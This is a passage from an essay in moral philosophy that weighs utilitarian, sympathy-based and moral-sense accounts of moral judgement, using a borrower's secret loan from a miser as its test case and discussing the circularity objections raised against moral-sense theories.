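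A tidy version of the utilitarian answer is usually associated with the twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* lists him among those who drew on Sidgwick's book. This version divides moral thinking into two levels. At the everyday level, people follow fairly simple rules and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they consider which rules and feelings would have the best results, and what to do when the rules conflict. The borrower who feels that she must repay is thinking at the everyday level, which is good because people in debt are poor judges of whether their creditors need the money.

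The case of the secret loan is still a problem for the two-level theory because, by stipulation, the borrower has judged correctly. Someone who considers the case at the critical level and accepts all the facts has to conclude that keeping the money does more good. The theory can explain why she feels obliged to repay, and why it would be unwise to encourage her to feel otherwise, but it does not show that repaying is right. It implies that her feeling, though generally useful, is misleading in this case.

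Mill sometimes suggested another answer. He wrote that when people refrain from an act that would do good in the particular case, they should be aware that it belongs to a class of acts that would do harm if everyone went in for them, and that their duty to refrain rests on this. If borrowers generally kept the money from secret loans, nobody would lend in secret, and some people in need would have no one to borrow from. But the borrower might reply that her act belongs to a much smaller class, that of keeping money borrowed from a miser who will never use it, when her family needs it and no one else will find out. Even if every such borrower did the same, the harm might be small.

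A utilitarian who judges by rules can answer that this exception would make a bad rule to teach, because too many borrowers would persuade themselves that their lender was a miser and their secret was safe. The simple rule "repay your debts" would do more good, so on this view the borrower ought to obey it. Most people want this verdict, but the borrower can ask why she should follow a generally useful rule when breaking it would be more useful. Someone who cares only about happiness has no obvious answer, and to reply that rules matter for their own sake is to value something besides happiness.

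Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, objected more broadly to separating utilitarian theory from people's dispositions. A utilitarian who separates them has to justify honesty by its results without being disposed to think of it that way. A borrower may find this difficult, because if she remembers in everyday life that her reluctance to default is only a useful habit, she may start looking for occasions when it is not useful.

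### Why nobody could calculate exactly

Utilitarians usually defend rules by pointing out that people lack time and are biased. Research on computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to solve a problem, gives a more general reason for rules. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) analyses how hard it is to find the action with the best outcome. It simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent can consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that immediately gives the moral value of any outcome. Choosing the best of several single actions is then easy, because doubling the number of actions only about doubles the work.

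The difficulty begins when the agent can combine actions, because the value of a combination may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. The borrower might do well to confess her difficulties and repay half, even though either step alone would make matters worse. If she has n possible steps, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check. The number grows even faster if order matters, for example if confessing first would have a different effect from paying first.

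With four possible steps, she has to check 15 combinations, or 64 if order matters. With ten, she has to check 1,023, or almost ten million if order matters. Thirty steps give more than a billion combinations even if order is ignored, and checking one every second would take about 34 years. Real people also have no oracle, so they must predict the outcomes themselves.

Stenseke pointed out limits to such results. Small problems remain manageable, and some large ones have a structure that allows shortcuts. People may also accept an answer close to the best, though they then need to decide how close is close enough. He found similar problems in rule-based ethics, so the difficulty does not favour the opponents of utilitarianism. But it is very unlikely that anyone reaches moral judgements by calculating the exact best outcome over all the courses of action open to them. A utilitarian who makes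 only the claim about justification can accept this.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat ethical theories as different shortcuts for thinkers with limited resources. A thinker who takes more people and relationships into account has less capacity to follow consequences further into the future, and vice versa. They judge a shortcut by its *regret*, the value it loses compared with what a thinker without limits would achieve. Measuring regret requires a definition of what the unlimited thinker is trying to achieve. They define this aim as a total of welfare over time, and say they are not arguing for any particular moral values. If promises matter for their own sake, the unlimited thinker would aim at something else, and "keep your promises" might be part of that aim rather than a shortcut to it.

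### What the welfare figures do not settle

Even someone with unlimited reasoning ability who knew how well everyone would fare under every policy would have to decide how to combine those levels of well-being. Suppose policy A gives two people 10 units of well-being each, while policy B gives one of them 25 and the other nothing.

| Rule for combining | Policy A (10 and 10) | Policy B (25 and 0) | Better policy |
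|---|---|---|---|
| Add the figures | 20 | 25 | B |
| Look only at the worst-off person | 10 | 0 | A |
| Add the square roots | 6.3 | 5 | A |

Adding square roots gives extra weight to people who have little. A gain from 0 to 10 raises the total by 3.2, while a gain from 10 to 25 raises it by only 1.8. The figures already measure well-being, so this extra weight is separate from the familiar point that money does more good to the poor. The rule still favours B once the first person gets more than 40 units, whereas someone who looks only at the worst-off person will prefer A however much the first person gets.

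Mill thought that the principle of utility contained all the impartiality it needed. In reply to the philosopher Herbert Spencer, he wrote that it treats equal amounts of happiness as equally desirable, whoever feels them, and that if it presupposed anything, it was only that the truths of arithmetic apply to happiness. But arithmetic includes square roots as well as addition, so it doesn't determine how to combine different people's happiness. Impartiality doesn't determine this either, because under all three rules in the table the two people could change places without altering the result. To justify simple addition, Mill also needed his premise that each unit of happiness counts the same, however much happiness the person already has. The advocate of the worst-off person rejects that premise.

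Sidgwick noticed part of the problem in *Methods of Ethics*. He wrote that the utilitarian formula seems to give no answer when two distributions contain the same amount of happiness, such as 10 and 10 against 20 and 0, so it needs an additional principle of just distribution. He did not suggest that fairness could outweigh a larger total like the one in policy B.

A similar question is how much later welfare should count. Kanwal and colleagues count it for less than earlier welfare, multiplying it by a number below 1 for each step into the future. With a multiplier of 0.9, a benefit of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 3.5. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that a mere difference in time is no reason to care less about a moment of someone's life, though he allowed for the future being less certain. Knowing how well people will fare at each time is not enough to tell which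 view is correct.

### Sidgwick's intuitions

Sidgwick openly based his argument on what he called "rational intuitions". He held that, seen impartially, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's, and that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, not merely at a part of it. He deduced from these premises that each person should regard anyone else's good as much as his own, except where it is smaller or harder to know or attain. He compared his moral axioms with the mathematical axiom that adding equals to equals gives equals.

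One of these axioms is that I ought not to prefer my own lesser good to the greater good of another. Moving from policy A to policy B takes 10 from the second person and gives 15 to the first. If the axiom applies to gains and losses, the second person ought to accept the change. Sidgwick found the duty to make this kind of sacrifice as evident as mathematics, but someone who favours A will not, especially since the second person ends up with nothing.

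Scholars disagree about how heavily Sidgwick relied on such axioms. According to Skelton's *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (2010), Peter Singer read him as justifying utilitarianism by self-evident propositions, whereas John Rawls thought he justified it by showing that it fits common-sense morality better than its rivals. On Rawls's reading, people's existing moral judgements support the theory. On either reading, Sidgwick needed something besides estimates of welfare to justify utilitarianism.

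Sidgwick was also not satisfied that he had refuted egoism. According to the standard view described in *A More Reasonable Ghost*, he came to think that pursuing one's own greatest happiness was as defensible as pursuing everyone's. An egoist can agree with a utilitarian about all the consequences of an act but care only about those that affect her own happiness.

Hutcheson would have expected this, since he thought a reason justifies an action only to someone whose moral sense already approves of what the reason points to. Sidgwick can reply, as an intuitionist, that he sees by reason that the principle of impartial benevolence is true. He then doesn't need Hutcheson's moral sense, but he has to concede that some moral knowledge does not come from assessing outcomes.

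### How utilitarians can reply

Utilitarians can point out that every ethical theory needs starting premises, and that theirs needs only one or two. Someone who believes in separate duties of honesty, gratitude and fairness needs several and, as Mill complained, has no way to decide between them when they conflict. This gives utilitarians an advantage, but a smaller one if they also need premises about distribution and time. A simple theory may also still be wrong about the loan.

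Sidgwick gave a further reason to trust his axioms over the rule against breaking promises. He thought nobody had explained the origin of the axioms in a way that showed them likely to be false. If moral rules arose because they promoted people's well-being, as many theories claimed, this tended to support his view that the rules were subordinate to benevolence. It does give some support, but a rule that arose because it was useful can later turn out to matter for other reasons.

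The most ambitious reply tries to derive the rule of addition from rational choice, without an intuition about how to combine people's welfare. The argument is associated with the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that a woman has to choose between policies A and B before she knows which of the two people she will be. She has an equal chance of being either. According to standard decision theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest *expected utility*, found by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. If the figures for well-being are her utilities, the calculation is:

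- Policy A: ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10
- Policy B: ½ × 25 + ½ × 0 = 12.5

She chooses B even if she cares only about herself, because she might turn out to be anyone and so adds up everyone's welfare. In effect she chooses the highest average well-being, which is also the highest total when the number of people is the same.

The argument depends on what the figures measure. In decision theory, a person's utilities represent her preferences between gambles, so assigning 25, 10 and 0 to three lives implies that she would rather take an even chance of the best and the worst than have the middle one for certain. If the figures instead measure how well each life goes, she might reasonably be more cautious. For example, if her utilities are the square roots of those figures, her expected utility is 3.2 under policy A and 2.5 under policy B, so she chooses A. Harsanyi's defenders can insist that preferences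 between gambles are the best measure of well-being, but that is a substantial claim about welfare, and the argument needs it.

The argument also requires a reason to ask what someone would choose if she did not know who she was. The person who will get nothing under policy B may already know this. She can admit that she would have chosen B in ignorance and still reject it now, without making any mistake about her own interests. To tell her to set aside what she knows is to ask her to be impartial, and the argument has given her no reason to be.

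Mill thought people learn impartiality by living together. He wrote that equals can share a society only if everyone's interests count equally, so people who live among equals grow up unable to imagine disregarding others completely. This could explain how impartiality arises without a moral sense. But Mill made an exception for masters and slaves, who can live in one society without everyone's interests counting equally. A slave owner who has never had to treat his slaves as equals could accept Mill's whole account of how people become impartial and still ask why he should count their happiness as equal to his own.

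## The case for building moral judgement from sympathy and learning

In a dissertation of 1731, the clergyman John Gay explained moral approval as a learned association with pleasure. People find that honest and generous conduct makes them happier, so they begin to take pleasure in the conduct itself, and the pleasure stays when they have forgotten the benefit or when there is none. A miser comes to love money in much the same way. He first wants it for what it buys, but gradually takes pleasure in the money itself, until he would rather go cold than spend it on fuel. In *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, Lustila (2017) argues that Gay was also the first modern philosopher to make universal happiness the aim of moral action. On Gay's theory, though, a person can approve of honesty without thinking about happiness, and without a moral sense. Later writers changed the mechanism but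 agreed with him that approval is a distinctive response that develops from ordinary mental capacities.

David Hartley, a physician, based his psychology on association in *Observations on Man* (1749). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley*, he used the word first for a bodily process that generates ideas, and then for the way perceptions, thoughts and emotions link and fuse. He observed that temperate people enjoy better health and a better reputation, while intemperate people suffer illness and shame. On his account, such pleasures and pains recur in many combinations and spread from one virtue to the next. Eventually a person feels a general pleasure at the thought of her own good actions, guilt at the thought of her bad ones, and love for virtue in other people.

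This offers an answer to Hutcheson, who argued that custom and education cannot give people new ideas. If feelings fuse, the result can differ from each of the feelings that went into it. Association also explains why Hutcheson's traveller does not admire the Greek miser whose buried treasure he profits from. The traveller has met other misers, few of whom did him any good, and one windfall does not undo what he has learned about misers.

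Hartley challenged anyone who believed in a moral instinct to produce a moral judgement that did not depend on earlier associations. He thought that people form some associations so early, and repeat them so often, that they mistake them for instincts or self-evident axioms. He would presumably have said the same of the axioms that Sidgwick later compared with mathematics. But the challenge is not quite fair, because anyone old enough to express a moral judgement has been forming associations for years. Believers in a moral instinct would therefore struggle to produce a clear example even if they were right.

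Explaining the love of honesty by association also makes it too similar to the love of money. A miser doesn't expect other people to love his coins and doesn't blame them if they don't, but someone who approves of honesty expects others to approve of it too. Hume's theory explains this difference.

### Hume on sympathy

Hume thought that a person comes to approve of someone in several steps. Suppose a woman hears about a doctor in another town who sat up all night with a frightened child. She first uses reason, which Hume thought people need to get the facts right, to work out what kindness like his does for the people around him. She then imagines the relief of the child and the parents, and through sympathy she feels some of it herself. As Hume put it, the idea "affects us by sympathy, and is itself a kind of pleasure". Finally, her pleasure attaches to the doctor's character and becomes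 approval. If he had been cruel, she would have shared the child's misery and disapproved of him.

Like Hutcheson, Hume thought that facts alone are not enough for moral judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains that a being completely indifferent to other people would have no preference between outcomes. But Hutcheson took the pleasure of approval as a basic fact about people, whereas Hume traced it to the pleasure of the people the doctor helps.

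Hume also explained why people do not blame each other for accidents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he held that someone is to blame for a harmful action only if a lasting passion or trait of character caused it. An onlooker who shares the victim's pain still has to trace that pain to a trait such as cruelty before she can blame anyone.

### Correcting for distance

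People sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with their countrymen than with foreigners. Yet Hume noticed that they give "the same approbation to the same moral qualities in China as in England". If approval simply followed sympathy, people would admire a kind doctor in their own street far more than an equally kind one abroad.

His explanation is practical. People's positions keep changing, and a distant stranger may soon become an acquaintance. If everyone praised and blamed only from their own position, they would contradict one another and their own earlier judgements, and could hardly hold a conversation about anybody's character. So they settle on "some common point of view". To judge a man's character, they set aside their own dealings with him and sympathise with the people who ordinarily live and work with him. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen (2013), in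 *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, adds that without a shared standpoint people's quarrels would multiply, because they blame both those who do wrong and those who refuse to join in the blame. People don't need this kind of agreement about the value of coins, so a miser can love his money even if nobody shares his feeling.

Hume admitted that the passions "do not always follow our corrections". The woman may know that the foreign doctor is just as kind and still feel less warmly towards him. Her verdict must then be more than her feeling at the time, and closer to a judgement about what she would feel from the common point of view. Hume's theory is therefore less purely a theory of feeling than it first appears, although it still builds moral judgement from sympathy and ordinary reasoning.

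Michael Slote, a philosopher who gives empathy an even larger role, leaves out this correction. He holds that the obligation not to kill is stronger face to face than from the air, because killing face to face shows a greater lack of empathy. Kauppinen tests this with two murderers. One is a soldier who shoots an Afghan family to relieve his frustration. The other is a drone operator in Miami who fires a missile at a family's hut for the same reason, knowing they are inside. The soldier may be more chilling, but a family surely has as strong a right not to be killed by a missile as by a bullet. If so, empathy without the correction is a poor guide to right and wrong.

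Some evidence suggests that people can correct their feelings. Eran Halperin and colleagues showed Israeli participants slides designed to make them angry with Palestinians, and asked some of them to respond coldly and analytically, like scientists. Those participants reported less anger and more support for conciliatory policies than the others. The researchers found a similar effect, lasting five months, in a second experiment about the Palestinian bid for United Nations membership. Kauppinen, who describes these studies, points out that a scientist's detachment differs from an impartial spectator's, and that nobody asked the participants for moral judgements.

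Prinz thinks that people rarely take up a common point of view, and that empathy is probably the main obstacle because it favours people who are nearby or similar to us. Hume's practical argument is also limited, because it gives people a reason to correct their sympathies only for the sake of those they need to get along with. Slave owners could reach a common point of view with one another without consulting any slaves, so Mill's difficulty about masters and slaves returns.

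### Smith's impartial spectator

Kauppinen also objects to Hume's version, in which people judge a man by the pleasure of those close to him. By that standard, they would think highly of Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, because his cronies no doubt liked him.

Smith, who also argued against Hutcheson's moral sense, changed the feelings the onlooker shares to the gratitude of people the agent has helped and the resentment of people he has wronged. Unlike pain, resentment depends on why someone acted as well as on what happened. If a stranger steps on a passenger's foot by accident, it may hurt as much as a deliberate stamp, but the passenger has less to resent. Smith held that someone deserves punishment when his victim feels a resentment that every reasonable person would be ready to share.

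People judge themselves in a similar way. They imagine how an impartial spectator would see their conduct, and they approve of it if they can sympathize with their own motives from his position. Smith thought that habit and experience make this so easy that people hardly notice doing it. But he also thought that it depends on the company they keep, and that moral sentiments are most easily corrupted when an indulgent, partial spectator is nearby and the impartial one is far away. This fits a society of slave owners well. Smith can explain what they got wrong, since an impartial spectator would share the slaves' resentment, but his theory doesn't ensure that slave owners will consider that spectator's view.

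People can't imagine the impartial spectator's reaction to everything they judge. Smith thought that they notice which kinds of action please or displease them in particular cases, and form general rules that they can rely on when illness or a bad mood distorts their feelings. Kauppinen develops this into a two-stage theory. A person first learns that a certain kind of action is wrong, either through her own corrected empathy in a few clear cases or from the people who brought her up, who learned it that way. She then judges most later cases by recognising that they involve that kind of action, so she can condemn a fraud against ten thousand shareholders without imagining how each of them feels.

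### Rules backed by an aversion to suffering

Another philosopher, Shaun Nichols, starts with rules. On his theory, as Kauppinen describes it, people learn all sorts of rules from their culture. They also find some actions upsetting regardless of the rules, partly because other people's distress is contagious. When a rule forbids something that already upsets them, they treat it as more than a convention and think it would hold even if no authority had made it. Nichols calls such rules "sentimental rules" and counts moral rules among them. The aversion to suffering behind these rules is not itself moral, since a child's crying can be just as upsetting when the child has fallen as when someone has hit them.

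Someone can apply such a rule without feeling anything at the time. The feelings influence which rules last over generations, because parents are more likely to pass on rules that match their feelings. That could explain why rules against harming people are so widespread.

Kauppinen objects that Nichols explains how moral rules survive without explaining where they come from. He finds it implausible that people began with many random rules and then lost the ones that stirred no emotion. He also argues that distress spreads less easily from people who are far away, yet people do not adopt a rule that hurting distant strangers for gain is less bad. Nichols has a fair answer to the second point, because a rule against hurting people covers strangers once someone has learned it. He has more trouble explaining why people sometimes condemn what their culture taught them to accept.

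### Learning a moral point of view

Some children of about six stop eating meat even though their families eat it. When they explain why, they mention animal suffering more than children from vegetarian families do. The philosopher Peter Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, cites these "independent vegetarians" as evidence that children can arrive at moral concerns that the people around them do not share.

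Railton argues that people learn morality with the same general abilities they use to learn about everything else. He compares this to how a rat learns a maze. The rat forms a map of the whole maze and a sense of where things lie from its own position. While it rests, its brain rehearses routes, including short cuts it has never taken. Railton suggests that a child builds a similar map of the people around her. She learns who is kind, reliable or dangerous, works out what would happen if someone acted a certain way, and imagines how the people affected would feel. Railton calls these processes causal and empathic simulation, and he thinks they can produce moral learning without an innate moral faculty.

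To defend this claim, Railton needs a test of what counts as moral that does not assume a particular ethical theory. He proposes six criteria. Scientific inquiry also aims to meet the first five, while the sixth is specific to morality.

| Criterion | What it requires | How a child could come to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Correcting for one's own position and interests | She predicts people better if she sees them from more than her own point of view |
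| Generality | Judging by features that other cases can share | She looks for patterns that will hold in new situations |
| Consistency | Treating like cases alike | She expects similar people and actions to have similar effects |
| Independence of authority | Not relying on somebody's say-so | She learns from what she observes as well as from what adults tell her |
| Guidance of thought and action | Letting the judgement affect what one believes and does | She uses what she has learned about people to decide whom to trust and help |
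| Concern with harm and benefit | Giving direct weight to the good or harm of those affected | She simulates what other people feel and comes to care about it |

The sixth criterion allows that morality involves more than harm and benefit. Railton points out that deontologists, too, usually recognise duties to avoid harming people and to help those in need.

His argument for the first four criteria is mainly about prediction. A baby depends almost completely on other people, and she can predict their behaviour better from their wants than from her own. She also needs to know if an adult plays favourites, even if he is treating her well now, because his favourites can change. Research on trust fits this argument. As children get older, they become more willing to believe an unfamiliar person who has proved reliable over a familiar carer who has been less reliable.

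Prediction alone cannot explain the concern for others that the last criterion requires. A swindler may predict his victims' feelings very well and use this against them. Railton therefore looks for signs that children care about other people even when they gain nothing from it. At nine or ten months, babies who see someone in distress begin to turn from their own upset towards the other person. Between twelve and sixteen months, they try to find out what is wrong, and they help without reward or encouragement. By three or four, they resist harming someone even under a new rule made by an adult. Dwyer takes children's grasp of the difference between moral and conventional rules as evidence of an innate capacity, while Railton takes it as evidence of spontaneous learning.

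Adults show a similar concern. In an experiment by Crockett and colleagues that used real money and real but small electric shocks, adults were on the whole willing to pay more to spare a stranger a shock than to spare themselves one. Brain imaging suggests a possible mechanism. When people watch or imagine someone else's pain, their brain activity partly overlaps with the activity their own pain produces. According to Railton, they mainly simulate the unpleasantness of the pain rather than its physical sensation.

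A child who learns from experience will also learn the prejudices of her society. Railton cites evidence that implicit bias is not fully established until about the age of six, and that it tends to favour groups with high status. Even members of a stigmatised group often share the negative stereotypes about it, which loyalty to their own group does not easily explain. He thinks adults can become more impartial by widening their experience, especially by working with members of other groups towards a common goal.

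### Is concern for others already moral?

Railton accepts that nobody can learn from nothing. Babies have to trust their senses and memory before they have any evidence that these are reliable, and he thinks they start with some trust in adults too. If babies must also start with sympathy, or with concern about harm, a believer in the moral sense may reply that Railton has admitted a moral disposition under another name.

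Sympathy in Hume's sense means coming to share another person's feeling. This is no more a moral disposition than catching a yawn is, and it can lead people to behave badly. Kauppinen imagines a mother who feels so strongly for her daughter that she pushes other people's children aside to get her a college place. A person can also share someone's pain and walk away to stop feeling it. Sympathy needs correction before it can support moral approval, and Hume thought people correct it because they need to get along.

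Concern is a harder case. Someone who shares a crying child's distress might comfort the child only to relieve their own feelings. Railton admits that if all empathy worked like this, it would be self-centred and would not meet his last two criteria. He needs people to want the child's suffering to end for the child's sake. But on his own account, concern with harm distinguishes morality from science. If people have that concern from the start, learning may extend and refine it but does not create it. Hutcheson, who thought that the moral sense approves above all of a desire for other people's happiness, could accept much of this.

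Concern might instead develop from a simpler response, such as distress. When adults see someone in pain, a response resembling distress begins within 60 to 400 milliseconds, and responses associated with taking another person's perspective follow at about 330 to 420 milliseconds. Railton suggests that the distress may work as an alarm, drawing attention to the sufferer as fear draws it to a threat. But the order of the two responses does not show that one produces the other, or that people learn to connect them. Some evidence also suggests that distress and concern are distinct, since people who are more prone to distress than to concern are more likely to withdraw when helping demands a lot of them. Railton acknowledges that nobody knows what mechanisms underlie infants' earliest reactions to help and harm.

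A better reply is that concern, even if innate, is not a tendency to approve or disapprove. Hutcheson himself distinguished benevolence from the sense that approves of it. A toddler who wants her brother to stop crying need not think that anyone has done wrong, and she might want the same if he had fallen over. To disapprove, she has to connect his pain with what somebody intended and expect other people to share her reaction. Hume, Smith and Railton offer explanations of how she could come to do this without a specifically moral faculty. If they are right, people do not need Hutcheson's moral sense to turn concern into moral judgement, even if the concern is innate.

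### The secret loan as a breach of convention

An onlooker who considers only this one act may well side with the borrower, because the borrower's family is easier to sympathise with than the miser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume held that natural kindness cannot fully account for justice, because people's "limited generosity" goes mainly to relatives and friends. But people are also an "inventive species", and have made rules of property and promising that let them cooperate more widely.

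Kauppinen explains that someone who considers the whole scheme of rules sympathises with everyone who benefits from it, and so comes to approve of it. An onlooker who takes the general point of view therefore considers far more people than the miser and the family, and she disapproves of the default.

The borrower disapproves of defaulting although a default takes almost nothing from any one person. Rule utilitarians had trouble with this because they wanted to show that repaying is right. Association can at least explain the disapproval. People have connected honesty with its benefits for so long that they dislike a default even when it does little harm. The borrower then values honesty rather as a miser values money, loving a means for its own sake. This explains why she feels that she must repay, but it doesn't show that she must, and she might lose the feeling once she knew its history.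 Hume was more optimistic, and thought that people who trace their moral feelings to sympathy will be pleased to find that they come from "so noble a source".

On Smith's theory, the miser's own reaction matters to the judgement. He will resent the borrower for breaking her word, even if he has little use for the money, and an impartial spectator could share his resentment. But the spectator would also feel for her family, so Smith has to explain why their need does not make the resentment unreasonable. On Nichols's theory, people might be less sure that the default is wrong. Because it causes hardly any suffering, they may treat the duty to repay more like a convention than they would treat a rule against hitting, unless other defaults have taught them to find defaulting upsetting.

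Railton thinks when people imagine an action, they also form an idea of the kind of person who could do it. They may trust that person less even if the action has good results. A friend who found out that the borrower had kept the money might hesitate to lend her more, even though the borrower was right about the consequences. But Railton does not think this distrust has to decide what someone should do in a single case.

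## The circularity objections to moral-sense theories

An onlooker who thinks that a borrower must repay a miser may appeal to her moral sense to justify her judgement. Critics have called answers like this circular for different reasons, and a theory may survive one objection but fail another. Some think that a moral sense does not explain why people approve of anything. Hume argued that a regard for virtue cannot be what first makes an action virtuous. More recent philosophers have doubted that anyone can define wrongness in terms of disapproval if disapproval already contains the idea of wrongness. Hutcheson's contemporaries asked what shows that the moral sense approves of the right things.

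### Explaining approval by a power to approve

"Moral sense" can look like a new name for the very thing it is supposed to explain:

1. People approve of kindness and disapprove of cruelty, and a theory should explain why.
2. Moral-sense theorists answer that people have a moral sense.
3. A moral sense is a power to approve of things like kindness and disapprove of things like cruelty.
4. So their answer is that people approve and disapprove because they have the power to do so.

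In the same way, it does not help to hear that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

The best reply is that step 3 leaves out most of what Hutcheson believed. *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson’s Illustrations upon the Moral Sense* (Tilley, 2012) explains that by a sense he meant a natural power to receive simple ideas, which cannot be broken down into other ideas, without any reasoning between the stimulus and the idea. Someone who bites into a strawberry does not infer that it is sweet. Similarly, a person who believes that an act came from benevolence approves of it at once. Her belief causes her approval, but it is not a premise from which she concludes that the act is good. Hutcheson's theory was not empty, because it contradicted Samuel Clarke and other rationalists of the time, who thought that approval came from the faculty that grasps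 mathematical truths.

Hutcheson's theory also has testable consequences. *Hutcheson and his Critics and Opponents on the Moral Sense* (Boeker, 2022) quotes him as writing that people cannot alter their moral perceptions while their opinion of the agent's motive stays the same, any more than they can make honey bitter. Suppose an onlooker admires a woman who nursed a sick neighbour. His admiration should fade if he learns that she was after an inheritance, but not if someone offers him money to despise her. If the moral sense were only a power to approve, either result would be possible.

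Hutcheson's theory still lacks a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shaftesbury did not explain in detail how the moral sense works, and the early sentimentalists appealed vaguely to divine providence to explain why it approves of benevolence. Hume's theory has an advantage because sympathy explains other things as well. Hume used it to explain why people are affected by the misery of any creature that can feel, human or not, when they see it close up or hear it vividly described, even if they are not judging anyone's character. Hume also had to leave something unexplained, but it is better to leave unexplained a capacity that accounts for many things than one introduced only to explain approval. The charge of emptiness therefore fails, although Hutcheson explains less than Hume does if Hume's mechanism works.

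This objection concerns how the mind produces moral judgements and how people acquired the ability to make them, not whether the judgements are correct. Few people can explain how they do mental arithmetic, but their answers can still be right.

### Hume's circle

Hume's argument begins with a claim about praise. He thought that people praise actions only as signs of motives, and that "the external performance has no merit". For example, someone may blame a man for failing to help a friend, then find out that he badly wanted to help and that something had prevented him. She takes back her blame and thinks as well of him as if he had done it. The argument continues:

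1. An action is virtuous only because of a virtuous motive.
2. Suppose that what first makes some kind of action virtuous is the agent's regard for its virtue.
3. Nobody can have a regard for an action's virtue unless the action is already virtuous.
4. By step 1, it is already virtuous only if some virtuous motive has made it so.
5. That motive must come before the regard for virtue, so the regard for virtue cannot be the first virtuous motive.

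Hume's example is a father who neglects his child. People blame him because his neglect shows a lack of natural affection. A cold father might look after his child purely from duty, but Hume thought he would have no duty to do so if parents had no duty to feel affection.

Cruise, in *Hume's Justice and the Problem of the Missing Motive*, thinks the argument is better understood as a regress. Suppose a man visits his sick aunt because it is virtuous to visit her. On Hume's theory, this means he visits her because the visit would be virtuous if someone made it from a certain motive. If that motive is also a regard for the virtue of visiting, it refers to a further motive, and so on without end, without ever specifying the motive. Cruise points out that replacing the regard for virtue with a mere belief that the visit is virtuous does not help, because the belief also refers to an unspecified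 motive.

*Hume, Justice and Sympathy* (Botros, 2015) describes the circularity in two ways. First, the explanation relies on the notion it was supposed to explain. Second, something would have to cause itself, because regard for an action's virtue would have to produce the virtue that people then regard.

Hume accepted that people sometimes act from duty alone. A man who feels no gratitude may hate himself for it and return favours anyway. He may hope to acquire the feeling by practice, or at least to hide from himself that he lacks it. But Hume thought such a man can act from duty only because gratitude is common in human nature and people admire it.

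The argument is a problem for anyone who thinks both that actions get all their merit from motives and that the basic virtuous motive is a regard for virtue. Shaftesbury came close to this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, in his view, a virtuous creature must act for the very reason that something is worthy and honest. But he also held that the moral sense approves of pity, kindness and gratitude, which people can feel before they reflect on them. He could therefore say that these feelings are already good, and that a person becomes virtuous by valuing them. His view would be circular only if he held that kindness has no merit until the kind person acts on it because it is worthy.

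Hutcheson avoids circularity more easily because he distinguished two sorts of reason. *Exciting reasons* move a person to act and presuppose some desire or affection, while *justifying reasons* lead people to approve of an action and presuppose a moral sense. If a woman feeds a hungry child because she wants the child to be well, her benevolence moves her to act without her needing to think about virtue, and an onlooker's moral sense approves of that benevolence. In his *Illustrations*, the second part of the Online Library of Liberty's *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections*, Hutcheson made a point rather like Hume's. He agreed that people often do good for the pleasure of self-approval, but noted that this pleasure depends on an existing tendency to approve.

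Hutcheson's way of avoiding the circle makes honesty hard to explain. Hume looked for a natural motive that could give merit to repaying a loan, and considered kindness towards the lender. This motive fails if the lender is an enemy, or a rake whom money would only harm, or if the borrower's own family is in need. Hume also noted that an owner has a claim on everybody to leave his property alone, though most people feel no particular kindness towards him. Concern for the public also fails as a motive, since the public has no interest in whether a borrower repays a secret loan. Hutcheson thought that people admire benevolence, but benevolence seems to favour the family of the woman who repays the miser, so it is hard to see what they admire in her. Hutcheson can reply that benevolent people support generally useful rules, but he then faces the same difficulty as the rule utilitarians.

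Hume concluded that the sense of justice arises "artificially, tho' necessarily from education, and human conventions". Scholars dispute whether this removes the circularity from his own account. Botros counts seven places where Hume states without reservation that a virtuous action needs a motive distinct from the sense of its morality. But Hume also wrote that people have no real and universal motive for honesty except a regard for honesty, and he never named another adequate one.

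Annette Baier suggested that the missing motive is self-interest, once people have learned to pursue it through shared rules. Botros cites Rachel Cohon's objection that a prudent person will not perform a just act if she sees no connection between it and her interests. The borrower in the secret loan case may well see none. Knud Haakonssen suggested instead that the natural motive is one people only imagine. Cruise argues that the motive must be artificial, meaning that people can have it only when there are conventions, and that it must involve following those conventions consistently. An example might be "I am repaying because that is how loans work". This motive involves no thought of virtue, so it avoids the circle. Hume could then say that people admire it because they sympathise with everyone who benefits from the practice of lending.

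Step 1 is the easiest part of the argument to reject. An intuitionist may hold that repaying is right, whatever the borrower's motive, because she agreed to repay. She can then recognise that it is right and repay for that reason, without circularity. Hume would answer that agreements bind people only because of a convention, but this is a separate argument.

Hume's circle is relevant to justification, since step 1 concerns what makes an action virtuous. His conclusion about honesty concerns origin. Neither affects the question of what produces moral judgements, because an onlooker could judge the borrower by a moral sense whatever the borrower's motive.

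### Defining wrongness by disapproval

The next objection applies to attempts to say what "wrong" means:

1. "Wrong" means "deserving disapproval".
2. People disapprove of things that they do not think morally wrong, such as Wagner's music, so the disapproval in the definition must be moral disapproval.
3. To disapprove of something morally is to feel that it is wrong.
4. So "wrong" means "deserving the feeling that it is wrong".

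Nobody could learn the meaning of the word from this definition. Hutcheson made a similar complaint about the rationalists. When they justified pursuing the public good by saying it is best that everyone be happy, he asked what they meant by "best". If they meant "morally best", he wrote, "they explain the same Word by itself in a Circle". If they meant "happiest", they still had to say why anyone should approve of other people's happiness.

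Hutcheson did not need to define moral approval, because he thought it was a simple idea that people know by having it, like the taste of honey. But this requires a feeling that people can recognise as the moral one. In the twentieth century, A. J. Ayer likewise described moral judgements as expressing a special "ethical feeling". In *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, Kauppinen (2009) says it is false that people have a distinctive feeling whenever they sincerely judge that something is wrong. For example, a magistrate convicting her fortieth dangerous driver of the month may judge that he did wrong but feel only tired.

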